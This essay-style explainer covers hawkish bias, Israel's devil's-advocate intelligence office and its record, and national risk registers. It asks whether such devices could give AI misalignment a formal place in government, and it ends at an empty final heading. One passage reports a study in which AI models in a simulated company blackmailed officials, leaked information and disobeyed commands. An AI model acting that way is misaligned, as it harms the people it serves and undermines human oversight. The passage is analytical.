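# Devil's-advocate units and national risk registers as checks on hawkish bias, and whether they could give AI misalignment a place in government

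## What hawkish bias is and what these devices are meant to change

Hawkish bias is a systematic tendency to see more hostile intent in rivals, and more value in confronting them, than the evidence supports. Critics of security agencies often add that officials who spend their careers watching for enemies give too little attention to dangers that don't come from an enemy, such as a pandemic, a failing power grid or an AI system that does something its makers never intended.

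Governments have tried two kinds of remedy. One is the challenge mechanism, a standing procedure that subjects an assessment to contrary argument before it reaches the people who decide. Devil's advocates and red teams are both examples. A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. Israeli military intelligence set up such an office after the surprise attack of 1973. A red team challenges an organisation's plans or assessments, often by thinking as an opponent would. AI companies also use the term for people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is a different job.

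The other remedy is a risk register, a list in which officials score each risk for likelihood and impact. They usually also assign each risk to an owner, the department or official answerable for assessing and preparing for it. The British government's register uses the same scale for accidents and natural hazards as for hostile acts.

### The case that hawks win too often

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), an article in the magazine Foreign Policy, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that the human mind favours hawkish advice. They had listed the biases found in forty years of psychological research, and every one helped the hawks. Their longer chapter, *Hawkish Biases* (2009), worked through seven of these biases and asked the reader to picture a leader advised by a hawk and a dove. They claimed that ordinary errors of judgment will make the hawk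 more persuasive than he deserves to be.

Some of the seven distort a leader's view of the other side. People tend to explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In the classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought. They took the essays as sincere even when told that the writers had no choice of side. A diplomat who makes the same mistake will read a rival's defensive move as malice. People also overestimate how plainly others can see their good intentions. In 1950 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was sure that Chinese leaders could not doubt the peaceful purposes of the United Nations forces advancing through Korea, but China sent in almost 800,000 troops. People also value an offer less when it comes from an adversary. Israeli Jews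 rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians.

The other biases concern a leader's own prospects. Players in one experimental wargame were generally too optimistic about how they would do, especially those who attacked without provocation. Losses feel larger than equal gains, so each side in arms talks resents its own cuts more than it values the rival's. Most people offered a choice between a sure loss of $890 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000 take the gamble, although it loses $900 on average. A government losing a war faces a similar choice.

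The seventh bias, pseudo-certainty, is a small mistake in arithmetic. The chance that a country will lose a future war is

P(war) × P(losing, if there is a war).

Israeli hawks of the 1970s wanted to keep the Sinai peninsula because it would be valuable in a war with Egypt. But returning it might also make war less likely, and people who focus on the war itself tend to overlook that.

Three objections followed. The international-law blog Opinio Juris, in *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), recorded one from the conservative writer Matthew Continetti, who said that doves show the same biases just as often. A dove takes a rival's docility at face value, just as a hawk does a rival's hostility. Experiments that Kahneman and Renshon themselves cite partly support this. People in them credited the good acts of those they liked, and the bad acts of those they disliked, to lasting character,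 and explained away whatever did not fit. The attribution error therefore strengthens whichever view is already in place. Between enemies that view is hostile, which helps the hawk, but in a government that has decided a rival is harmless, the error would help the dove.

The fullest attack on the idea of hawkish bias, American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, uses historical cases. The writer points out that British and French generals underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939 and that statesmen were eager to believe them, and blames the doves for some 50 million deaths. In the American Civil War, General McClellan repeatedly overestimated his enemy and arguably prolonged the fighting. In 1914 Germany was determined to go to war with Russia, so anyone who suspected this was right. The writer finds it strange, after a century of Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, to treat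 excessive suspicion as the great failing of Western statesmen.

Kahneman and Renshon had already conceded part of this. They say that British hawks were right before the Second World War, and that a government may reasonably demand much better than even odds before it trusts a dangerous adversary. They claim that the biases push judgment past that prudent margin, though a biased hawk can still be correct.

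The reply is logically sound, but it makes the claim hard to test. It depends on a comparison with an objective observer whom nobody can consult, and hawks and doves disagree precisely about how large the prudent margin should be. Most of the experiments behind the seven biases had nothing to do with international conflict. The experiments make it plausible that hawks have an unearned advantage, but they don't show how large it is in real cabinet decisions. Kahneman and Renshon admit that they found no deep reason for the pattern, and they do not claim that it always holds.

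The third objection, from Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, is that the bias is real but may not be harmful, because overconfidence may be a credible signal of strength and so serve a country's selfish interests. That may be true, but a government that gains by looking confident in public still has reason to want accurate estimates in private.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as susceptible as individuals to three of these tendencies: valuing an offer less because it comes from a rival, seeing intent behind harm, and gambling to avoid a loss. Hierarchical groups did no better than flat ones, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. Involving more people in a decision is therefore not enough to correct these biases, which is the best argument for trying a more deliberate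 check.

### Three errors, and which device bears on each

Discussions of hawkishness often conflate three separate errors: being too certain of a shared view, being too alarmed about rivals, and overlooking dangers that don't come from an enemy. An agency can make any one of these errors without making the others.

The evidence is strongest for overcertainty. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and collected 63,130 judgments. Most questions were about matters of fact, such as whether NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defence. Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Friedman also computed each official's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated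 probability and the truth, so lower is better. The average official scored 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every question.

These were quick survey answers, and careful analysis may produce different errors. An earlier study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Overconfidence also seems correctable. Officials who first spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better).

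Friedman's evidence on alarm is less direct. In one experiment, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. This tendency towards false positives may contribute to the inflation of threats, as Friedman suggests, but the officials overestimated whichever proposition they were given, so how much alarm results depends on who writes the questions. Analysts who ask whether Iraq is building a bomb, as American analysts did in 2002, become more likely to mistake aluminium rocket tubes for centrifuge parts. Analysts who ask whether a ceasefire will hold should, by the same tendency, be too confident that it will.

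There is even less evidence for blindness to dangers without an enemy. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), that the more something hurts us, the more likely we are to think someone intended it. We forgive a stranger who brushes past us, for example, but suspect one who slams into us. If people link harm with intent, they may not see a hazard that nobody intended as a security matter at all. That last step is an inference, and what officials stand to lose, discussed below, is probably the stronger explanation.

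A devil's advocate is mainly a remedy for overcertainty. The advocate argues against whatever the consensus is, and so counters hawkishness only when the consensus is hawkish. If analysts agree that a rival is deterred, the advocate makes the case for alarm and becomes a hawkish influence. Israel created its office because its analysts had been complacent in this way. A devil's advocate is little help when analysts have overlooked a hazard, because the advocate needs an assessment to argue against and a neglected hazard may not have one. A red team that thinks as an opponent would is further limited to hazards that involve an opponent.

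A risk register most directly addresses blindness to hazards, because somebody has to write each hazard down, estimate it and assign it to a department. A common scale may also restrain alarm about rivals, because officials who rate a terrorist attack above a flood must do so in terms that a colleague can compare. A register does little to reduce overcertainty, because recording a wrong number doesn't correct it, and the neat format may make it look more reliable than it is.

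### A small model of blame

A model with invented numbers can illustrate the incentive to warn or to keep quiet.

Suppose an official thinks that a danger is real with probability p. If she warns and nothing happens, she takes blame F for a false alarm. If she keeps quiet and the danger arrives, she takes blame M for having missed it. Warning costs her (1 − p) × F on average, and silence costs her p × M. If she cares only about blame, she will warn when silence is the more expensive choice, which works out as

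p > F / (F + M).

If her penalty for a false alarm, F, is 1, her threshold for warning depends on M, her penalty for a miss. Missing an attack by a known enemy might end her career, so M might be 9, and she would warn at any probability above 10%. When nobody owns a danger, hardly anyone will ask afterwards why she in particular said nothing, so M might be 0.25, which raises the threshold to 80%. If the government then names her as the owner of that danger and M rises to 4, the threshold falls to 20%. She would now warn about a hazard she puts at 30%, which she would not have mentioned before the appointment, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

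In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe real agencies in similar terms, without these numbers. American agencies were blamed for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. In what Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong", an agency lowers its threshold for warnings after a miss and raises it again after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real dangers from false ones. Naming an owner has the same limit. It will lead to more warnings, and some of the extra ones will be mistaken.

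The model also distinguishes the estimate, p, which hawkish bias and overcertainty distort, from the threshold it has to clear, which blame sets. A government might try to change either. A devil's advocate can change the estimate, but persuading an official that an unowned danger stands at 30% rather than 5% still leaves it below her 80% threshold. Ownership can lower the threshold to 20%, but an owner who sincerely puts the danger at 2% will still stay silent. Naming an owner also doesn't guarantee a high M, because an official who expects to have moved on before a slow danger arrives may risk very little by ignoring it. Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies under erratic blame tend to build offices that symbolise a commitment and accomplish little else, and a devil's advocate or a risk owner could easily become one of those.

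### Misalignment, loss of control and bureaucratic standing

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 cites a study that illustrates the difference. Researchers gave autonomous AI models harmless business goals inside an imaginary company, and under pressure the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The models were misaligned, since nobody had asked for blackmail, but this was a test and nobody lost control of them. It would also have been loss of control if a real firm had handed such a system so much of its business that staff could neither follow its decisions nor switch it off.

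Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. The briefing distinguishes a passive route from an active one. In the passive route, people stop supervising systems that are too fast or opaque to follow, or that they trust too much. In the active route, a system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned.

Misalignment, then, is a danger without an enemy. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in October 2025, "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," but added that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

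Whether such a danger gets lasting attention depends on its bureaucratic standing, its formal place in government. There are four tests:

1. A named owner: a particular department or official answers for the risk.
2. A regular assessment: somebody must estimate the risk again on a fixed schedule, whether or not it is in the news.
3. Resources: the owner has staff and money to study the risk and prepare for it.
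4. A duty to respond: someone senior must reply to the assessment, even if the reply is a refusal to act.

In the model, an owner and a duty to respond increase the penalty for silence, while regular assessment and resources improve the estimate. A risk can have one of these without the others, and McCallum's speech alone provides none of them. Britain's science and technology department went further in autumn 2023, when it set up a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks, including loss of control. But coordinating other people's work on a risk doesn't necessarily make an office responsible for the result.

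## How Israel's devil's-advocate office works

Israel's devil's-advocate office is part of Aman, the army's intelligence directorate and the government's main source of strategic assessments. Its formal name is the Control Department, but it is better known as Ipcha Mistabra, a phrase from the Talmud meaning "the opposite appears true". Aman created it after failing to foresee the war of October 1973.

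### The reasoning that failed in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together on 6 October 1973, the fast day of Yom Kippur. Israel had the upper hand when the war ended on 24 October, but it had lost 2,689 people, according to *Agranat Committee*, the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's official account of the inquiry that followed.

Aman's leaders had thought war unlikely because of an argument that Israelis later called "the conception". It ran roughly like this:

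1. Egypt would go to war only for a grand campaign to retake large parts of the Sinai peninsula.
2. It would not attempt such a campaign without advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles, which it needed to offset the Israeli air force and hit targets deep inside Israel.
3. It did not have them yet.
4. Syria would not fight without Egypt.

If all four statements were true, war was unlikely, and Aman had good sources for them. But the first went out of date in 1972, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, settled on a limited war. His army would take a small part of Sinai under cover of the air defences it already had, and he hoped this would start a political process that returned the rest. Aman missed the change and kept interpreting each new fact using the old argument. Its leaders did not accept the massing of Egyptian and Syrian troops as evidence of a coming war.

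The heads of intelligence in the navy and the army's Northern Command thought they were watching preparations for an attack, but their assessments never reached Aman's leaders. The head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also disagreed with Aman, but Mossad had no formal responsibility for analysis. No procedure required anyone at the top to hear out people who doubted the conception.

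### What the Commission asked for and what the army built

In November 1973 the cabinet ordered an inquiry chaired by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat. The Agranat Commission (1974) had to examine what Israel had known about the enemy's moves and intentions, how officials had interpreted it, and how ready the army had been. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, the interim report called for four intelligence officers to be dismissed, including Eli Zeira, the head of Aman.

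The commissioners also blamed the way Israel had organised its intelligence. One organisation did all the evaluating, and the prime minister had no intelligence adviser who could offer an independent view. In the English text of their report, *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, they concluded that these arrangements had played a major role in the failure.

Their remedy was mainly competition from outside. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists four recommendations on intelligence:

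- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the military
- a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry, responsible for political analysis
- a narrower job for Aman's analysts, confined to military matters
- a new analysis unit in Mossad

The list does not include a devil's advocate inside Aman. According to other accounts, the Commission did recommend a mechanism and a culture of critical thinking within military intelligence. *פרקליט השטן* (*The Devil's Advocate*, Maarachot, 2023), a history of the office by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, draws on internal Aman documents. It traces the office to both the trauma of the war and the Commission's conclusions.

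Most likely, the Commission called for more critical thinking in general terms and the army decided what form that should take, which would reconcile these accounts. Shlomo Gazit, who replaced Zeira, formed the department inside Aman, although the commissioners had wanted to reduce Aman's dominance.

The rivals outside Aman did less well. Roll finds that most of the Commission's recommendations had no lasting effect, although Israel's analysis did become somewhat more varied over the years. Zvi Zamir, who led Mossad during the war, blamed Aman's refusal to change and the foreign and defence ministers, who did not want the prime minister to gain so much authority over intelligence. The devil's-advocate office may have survived partly because it was a small department within Aman and took no authority from any minister.

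### From a topic to a dissenting paper

Israel's devil's-advocate office is part of the army. Its staff have to choose what to challenge and how, so their work is usually less automatic than that of the fictional version many people know from the film *World War Z*. In the film, ten advisers in Israel's National Security Council study each big question, and if nine dismiss a danger, the tenth has to argue that it is real.

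Colonels have run the department. In early 2025, Israeli media reported that Aman was raising the head's rank to brigadier general, the same rank as its other senior commanders, according to All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*.

The head of the devil's-advocate office has reported directly to the chief of Aman since the mid-1980s, about a decade after the office began. This matters because a head who answered to the chief of research would be criticising his own superior's work.

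Sources conflict on whose work the department may criticise. According to All Israel News, when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, the department had authority only over the assessments of Aman's Research Division. Kobi Michael, reviewing the book by Sternberg and colleagues in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), describes a wider remit that also covered Aman's working methods and organisation. Michael's account is based on a study of internal documents, while the news report relays other media. Both could be right if the department's remit was formally broad but narrow in practice. In 2025, Aman planned to extend the department's authority to every unit in the directorate.

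The department works from the intelligence that Aman already holds. It also needs to know how the analysts interpret that intelligence, which it learns largely by attending their discussions. If the analysts come to resent the department, it may lose some of its access to those discussions.

A decision-maker may ask the department to challenge a particular assessment, or the department may choose a clearly written one itself. If Aman's view isn't written down in one place, the staff piece it together from presentations and minutes. They can also challenge an argument from the press, universities or foreign diplomats, since such arguments sometimes match what people in Aman think but have not written down.

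Every devil's-advocate paper begins with a short statement of the prevailing view. Sternberg and colleagues report that this is often the hardest part, because analysts write vaguely. Their example is an estimate that war has become more likely because of the risk of miscalculation. It leaves open whether the probability is now high or low. If war comes, the analysts were right, and if it doesn't, they can say that they never called it probable or that their warning prevented it. The department can't argue the opposite of such a statement until someone makes it precise, and that step can be useful even before the department starts to dissent.

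The staff then decide whether to contest the evidence or the way Aman has framed the question. Yossi Ben Ari, a former senior Aman officer, contested the evidence for the claim that Yasser Arafat had started the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. He spent about a month alone in a room, searching all the intelligence for an order from Arafat to launch the uprising or carry out attacks. He found none and concluded that Aman's leaders had no basis for the claim. Someone contesting the framing might have asked how Israel's own actions were driving the violence, which a search for an order could not answer.

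The department writes for both analysts and the decision-makers who rely on them. Eyal Pascovich writes in *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* (2018) that such a mechanism is meant to encourage doubt in both groups.

The method Sternberg and colleagues describe ends when the department delivers its work, and it does not require the Research Division, the chief of Aman or a minister to answer. The office therefore gives dissent an owner and some staff, but not full bureaucratic standing, which would also require that someone have a duty to respond. A written paper may still make a warning riskier to ignore, because a later inquiry can find it in the files.

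### Four ways to challenge the same estimate

For years the department's main product was arguing the opposite, but its staff have also used other approaches. Two of its officers described these in a 2017 article, and Sternberg and colleagues developed the scheme into four types. The table applies each type to a hypothetical Research Division estimate that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer. The devil's-advocate response is Sternberg and colleagues' own example, and the other three are illustrations added here.

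| Approach | What the department might write | Direction of reasoning | Main quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Hamas does intend to start a round of fighting this summer. | From a general claim to the details | Imagination |
| Shadow assessment | Hamas probably wants quiet, but the evidence is thinner than the division suggests. | From the details to a general claim | Rigour |
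| Alternative thinking | A smaller armed group could drag Hamas into fighting that its leaders don't want. | From a general claim to the details | Imagination |
| Peer review | The sources are strong, the inference from public speeches is weak, and it is unclear whether "intend" covers retaliation. | From the details to a general claim | Rigour |

A devil's advocate works like a lawyer representing a client. He collects everything that supports the opposite conclusion, leaves out whatever contradicts it, and lets the decision-maker judge between two complete cases.

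In a shadow assessment, the staff read the same intelligence as the analysts and report what they really think. If they agree with the division, the decision-maker can be more confident, and if they disagree, the discussion can concentrate on the disputed points. The staff have to know the material almost as well as the analysts do.

In alternative thinking, the staff look for blind spots. These may be conclusions that Aman has never drawn from information it already has, or subjects on which nobody has realised that information is missing. In peer review, reviewers test the original argument by listing its strengths, weaknesses and unclear points, without having to say whether its conclusion is wrong.

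A decision-maker should not give a devil's-advocate paper the same weight as a dissenting shadow assessment. The advocate would have written his paper whether or not Hamas was about to attack, so only the paper's contents can be evidence, not its existence. A sincere dissent is itself evidence, provided that the department dissents more often when the division is wrong.

To take invented numbers, suppose the division is wrong about one estimate in ten, and the department dissents from 60% of the wrong estimates and 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 estimates, the department will dissent from 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones. Since 6 of those 24 dissents are from wrong estimates, a decision-maker who sees a dissent should raise the chance they assign to an error from 10% to 25%. The division is still probably right, but the estimate is worth rechecking.

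The approaches also differ in what they can do about hawkish bias. Only the devil's advocate has to oppose the consensus, whether hawkish or calm. A shadow assessment or a peer review can show that the consensus is too alarmed or not alarmed enough, depending on the evidence. Alternative thinking is the most likely to reveal a danger that nobody has assessed, although the staff usually start from an existing argument and look for what it leaves out.

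### What makes the job difficult

The department can shock analysts with its criticism or raise it in discussion with them. To shock them, the staff gather tips informally, consult outside experts and former senior officers, and publish without warning. Sternberg and colleagues think the upset is useful because people who are angry or worried about being wrong start to pay attention. But a small office gets much of its information from the analysts it criticizes. If they stop inviting its staff to discussions, its papers will arrive late and miss relevant facts, which gives the analysts a fair reason to dismiss them.

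The gentler approach is to work with the analysts, writing joint papers or showing them the findings before publication. The analysts are then less likely to take the criticism personally, and may adopt some of it without the department getting any credit. But the larger group may win the critic over, or he may soften a harsh conclusion because he has to deliver it to colleagues. Sternberg and colleagues recommend a middle course, which is sensible but leaves each head of department to judge how much friction with analysts the department can survive.

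The staff also have to decide which subjects to cover and how much to write. If they keep returning to one subject, the analysts will suspect a grudge. If they write about everything, their papers lose their value and they take on subjects they don't understand. If they write too little, people forget the office exists. Some heads of the office also wanted to examine military operations and intelligence collection, but struggled to show that they had the expertise or the right.

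The department's small size makes all of this harder. It had two officers on 7 October 2023, according to All Israel News. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes nine teams of analysts in Aman alone, each covering a whole arena and the forces that affected it. Two people cannot write informed shadow assessments across that range, but they can argue the opposite of a few conclusions with much less preparation. The staff shortage therefore probably pushes the office towards arguing the opposite, the approach that tells a decision-maker least about what its own experts believe.

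The gap has also grown with the volume of intelligence. Sternberg and colleagues write that intelligence agencies face a flood of data, which they increasingly process with automated tools, including machine learning. A critic now needs time to read the material and enough technical skill to question how a machine selected it. In passages that Michael quotes in the INSS review, Sternberg and colleagues say the department is falling behind in both time and skill.

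Even a well-argued paper may not persuade anyone. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, a former head of the department, recalled that its conclusions rested on hypotheses and that opponents used this against it in discussions. He thought the department was much better at analysis than at persuasion. The problem is partly inherent in the work, because if the evidence for an unpopular view were conclusive, other analysts would probably hold that view already.

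The department's influence therefore depends heavily on one general, the chief of Aman. Michael reports that Sternberg and colleagues found a strong link between the department's effectiveness and the chief's trust in its head. The head's relations with the chief of research matter too. This is awkward because the department gets its standing from the organisation it is supposed to challenge. Many people in Israeli intelligence, including heads of research, doubt its value. A chief who agrees with them can keep the department but leave it understaffed and ignore what it writes.

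Tamir Hayman, a recent chief of Aman, decided to turn the department into a civilian body. A civilian head would have no military promotion at stake and might stay long enough to build expertise, but would lack rank in an organisation where authority depends on it. Whatever Hayman's reasons, the 2025 plan to put a brigadier general in charge suggests a shift towards giving the office more authority within the army's hierarchy instead.

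Sternberg and colleagues argue that Aman needs a separate office, even though it could avoid these difficulties by asking every analyst to use the same critical-thinking techniques. They say a culture of control can't exist without an institution of control. Analysts stake their identity on their intellect and will defend their conclusions, so somebody else has to look for the blind spots. Sternberg and colleagues accept that the people responsible for the assessments must still do most of the questioning, with the office there to keep reminding them to do it.

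### Why the model did not spread

Israel's other main intelligence services, Mossad and the domestic security service Shin Bet, made limited attempts at something similar. Officials also tried several times to set up a joint office for the whole intelligence community. Michael, summarising the book, calls all these attempts failures, and the model did not spread beyond Aman.

The two services' work may be part of the explanation. Roll notes that Mossad and Shin Bet concentrate on operations, although each has some analysts, so they would give a devil's advocate fewer broad assessments to challenge. Operational secrecy may also make it harder to let an outsider read the files.

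A joint office for all the intelligence agencies faced a different obstacle, because Israel has no equivalent of the US Director of National Intelligence or Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to bring the agencies' analysis together. In Aman, the Control Department can challenge an official view and take its dissent to the general responsible for that view. A joint office would have had to deal with several views and several chiefs, none of whom could make the others listen.

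Sternberg and colleagues ask whether the office should move to the national level and have a basis in law. That would make it less dependent on the goodwill of whoever runs Aman, and a law could require someone to answer its papers. But the move would take the staff further from the analysts' daily discussions, where they learn what to argue against.

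## What the Israeli office got right and wrong

Most of the public record of the office's work covers four episodes: Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, a missile strike on an Israeli warship in 2006, a secret Syrian reactor, and the Arab uprisings of 2011. Sternberg and colleagues recount all four in their Maarachot history. They rely largely on officers who took part and warn that each account is one-sided.

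### Lebanon: a calmer forecast than the army's

Israel had held a strip of southern Lebanon since the 1980s as a buffer against attack. It lost 235 soldiers there between June 1985 and early 2000, not counting the 73 who died in a 1997 helicopter disaster, according to Ynetnews' *Secrets behind Israel's historic withdrawal from Lebanon*. Its main opponent there was Hezbollah, a Shiite movement that Iran arms and funds.

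Aman expected that if Israel left without Syria's consent, Hezbollah would follow it to the border and beyond, and Israel would suffer more attacks and casualties than it did by staying. Amos Gilad, the head of research, told his staff that a withdrawal without an agreement left "no chance for quiet". Most of the army's generals also opposed leaving.

On 27 March 1998 the office, then under Colonel Shmuel Even, issued a formal paper arguing the opposite. It forecast that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. Colonel Even had no new intelligence and based his argument on what Hezbollah and Syria stood to gain or lose. Both had wanted Israel out for years, and large attacks inside Israel might bring its army back. Hezbollah's supporters in the south wanted to rebuild after a long war. Syria had been able to hurt Israel in Lebanon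 at little risk to itself, but would have to expect retaliation on its own soil if it sponsored attacks across the border.

Shlomo Kashi, who took over the office in November 1999, kept the forecast of calm but gave a different reason for it. He thought Hezbollah did not want Israel to leave, because it would lose its reason to exist without an occupier to resist. The two colonels had opposite accounts of what Hezbollah wanted, so at least one of them was wrong about its motives.

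Aman's leaders discussed Colonel Even's papers in a series of meetings and rejected them. In early 2000 an officer in the research division wrote a similar paper, which did not change the estimate either. Prime Minister Ehud Barak's staff were more receptive to the office, and Sternberg and colleagues say its papers helped Barak in his discussions.

In March 1999, while still in opposition, Barak promised to leave Lebanon within a year of forming a government. In February 2000 the chief of Aman complained in writing that Barak had not asked for an intelligence assessment before a major government discussion of the withdrawal. The BESA Center's *The Intelligence Dimension of the IDF's Flight from South Lebanon* (2020), by the retired intelligence analyst Raphael Bouchnik-Chen, raises the possibility that Barak had accepted the office's view over Aman's. More likely, the office's papers gave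 him arguments for a decision he had already made.

Israel left southern Lebanon on 24 May 2000. Over the next six years Hezbollah attacked less along the border and concentrated on a small disputed area called the Shebaa Farms. It abducted soldiers there in October 2000, and another abduction, in July 2006, started a war. The 1998 forecast holds up fairly well because the office had limited it to the next few years. In a second paper, from May 1999, the office wrongly said, without qualification, that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border.

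Bouchnik-Chen objects that the withdrawal left Israel worse off, because Hezbollah turned southern Lebanon into a fortified base for its growing stock of rockets. He adds that nobody in Israeli intelligence considered whether Hezbollah was deceiving them about its aims. This criticism applies more to the decision to withdraw than to the office's forecast, which was about attacks. But a prime minister who read only about attacks would have missed the danger of letting Hezbollah arm unhindered.

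On Lebanon, then, the office was less alarmed than the consensus.

### The missile: a warning that nobody answered

In April 2003 Kashi gave a lecture to naval intelligence officers on how to start from a hypothesis and look for evidence. As an example, the officers chose the question of whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli warships. The accepted answer was no. Kashi asked them whether Iran had such weapons, whether it would refuse to supply them, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. Iran made shore-to-ship missiles and had already given Hezbollah rockets with a range of 250 kilometres, so the officers saw no reason for either side to refuse.

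Kashi searched the files and found several reports of such missiles, some of which named or hinted at a long-range type called the C-802. He wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers and copied the letter to Aman's research offices, but nobody replied. The navy's researchers had drafted an answer in July 2003 but never sent it. They wrote that they knew of the reports, but that it made no sense for Iran to give a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation that was not a state. Kashi put the question in a file of unsolved problems and checked it every month, but he found nothing new and did not press the navy again.

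On 14 July 2006, two days into the war with Hezbollah, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the navy's ships. Most said no. That evening a C-802 missile hit the warship Hanit and killed four people on board. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a missile, according to *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog.

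The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog lists this among the cases where the office made an impact. The office was right, and more alarmed than the consensus, but Sternberg and colleagues concede that it changed neither the navy's assessment nor its preparations. The office did affect the inquiry afterwards. The investigating team initially blamed a lack of intelligence about the missiles. Nobody had asked Kashi to testify, but he heard about the meeting by chance, got himself invited and described his letter. The army then redid the intelligence part of the inquiry.

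### The Syrian reactor: a dissent from elsewhere

The office played only a small part in the discovery of Syria's reactor, and it misjudged the evidence.

Until mid-2003, Aman had rated the nuclear threat from Syria as close to nil. In January 2006 Major Y., a nuclear analyst in Aman, circulated a paper suggesting that Syria was building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. He had misjudged two earlier cases, suspecting an active programme in Iraq and doubting one in Libya, and he was afraid of looking ridiculous. So he called the paper a basis for brainstorming, presented alongside his theory the possibility that Syria had no military nuclear programme, and put "outside the box" in the title. He said later that he had presented it as a kind of devil's-advocate paper to protect his reputation.

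Some colleagues thought someone in Y.'s branch had lost their mind. The analysts responsible for Syria asked, in the title of a presentation on the subject, whether it was all a dream. But Y. had recommended searching for suspicious buildings near the river, and in July 2006 Aman's imagery analysts picked out the right one.

That November the office responded to a research division paper on the subject. The office accepted that Syria had crossed a line, but thought the work was at an early stage and amounted to secret research with possible nuclear uses. It based this assessment on how few people were involved and who they were. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that was well on the way to completion.

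The office was thus more alarmed than Aman had once been, but less alarmed than the nuclear analysts, who were right. Sternberg and colleagues say that the office also suffered a failure of imagination, and that a small office covering many subjects struggles to match specialists. It may still have helped indirectly, since a nervous major could present unpopular arguments in a recognised form.

### The Arab Spring: one alarm and one reassurance

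In its annual assessment for 2010, Aman's research division rated the main Arab regimes highly stable. It expected Egypt's ageing president, Hosni Mubarak, to hand power to someone from the existing elite. Aman's chief, Amos Yadlin, asked the office to argue the opposite, and it did so in August 2010. The office argued that Egypt's security establishment opposed a hereditary succession. It said that public anger was building and would probably break out when Mubarak died or was near death, and that the security chiefs would then use the protests to take power.

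Two years earlier, on Yadlin's instructions, the office had published a procedure for formal papers of this kind. The office writes only a few of these a year, and the research division must reply to each in writing and debate it in a meeting led by the chief of Aman or the head of research. These requirements don't apply to the several dozen other papers the office produces each year. The office asked for a response to the Egypt paper, but the division never circulated one or held the debate.

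One lieutenant colonel, the head of the Egypt analysts, did want his staff to hear the argument, and the office presented it to them on 17 January 2011. When the analysts asked what the office really believed, its staff agreed that an orderly succession was likely but said the danger from mass protest was greater than the analysts thought.

The uprising began eight days later, and Mubarak fell in February. The office had been more alarmed than the consensus and was partly right, though it expected the protests to come later. The argument it wrote as devil's advocate was also closer to what happened than its staff's own view of the succession. A devil's-advocate paper can therefore contain a useful idea that its writers think improbable.

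The office predicted less upheaval in Syria than the research division did. In June 2011 the division thought President Bashar al-Assad's regime would probably not survive. The office had argued since March that the regime would survive because Syrians feared chaos and sectarian violence, and later added that the United States would not try to remove Assad. In 2012 the division replaced its forecast with five scenarios, without giving their probabilities. Assad held on until December 2024, with help from Russia and Iran. Sternberg and colleagues admit that the office may not have predicted his survival for the right reasons. It is hard to say whether the office's view was more or less alarming than the division's, since the office expected more stability but also the survival of an enemy.

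### Did the office restrain the hawks?

The office was less alarmed than Aman about Lebanon, as Yossi Ben Ari was about Arafat's part in the second Palestinian uprising, and more alarmed about Hezbollah's missile and unrest in Egypt. But in these cases it never restrained a hawkish consensus by persuading the people who held it. On Lebanon, an elected prime minister overruled them.

A calm assessment can also help hawks. In 1982 Ariel Sharon, then defence minister, asked the office how Egypt would react if Israel invaded Lebanon. According to the 2011 Brookings article *The End of the Mubarak Era*, the office answered that Mubarak was cautious and would at most withdraw his ambassador. Sharon invaded that summer, and Mubarak complained but did little else.

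The estimate was accurate, but it also removed one reason not to go to war, because a government that expects one neighbour to stay quiet sees less risk in attacking another. How alarming the office's papers were compared with Aman's is therefore only a rough guide to whether they encouraged restraint.

### What the office wrote before 7 October 2023

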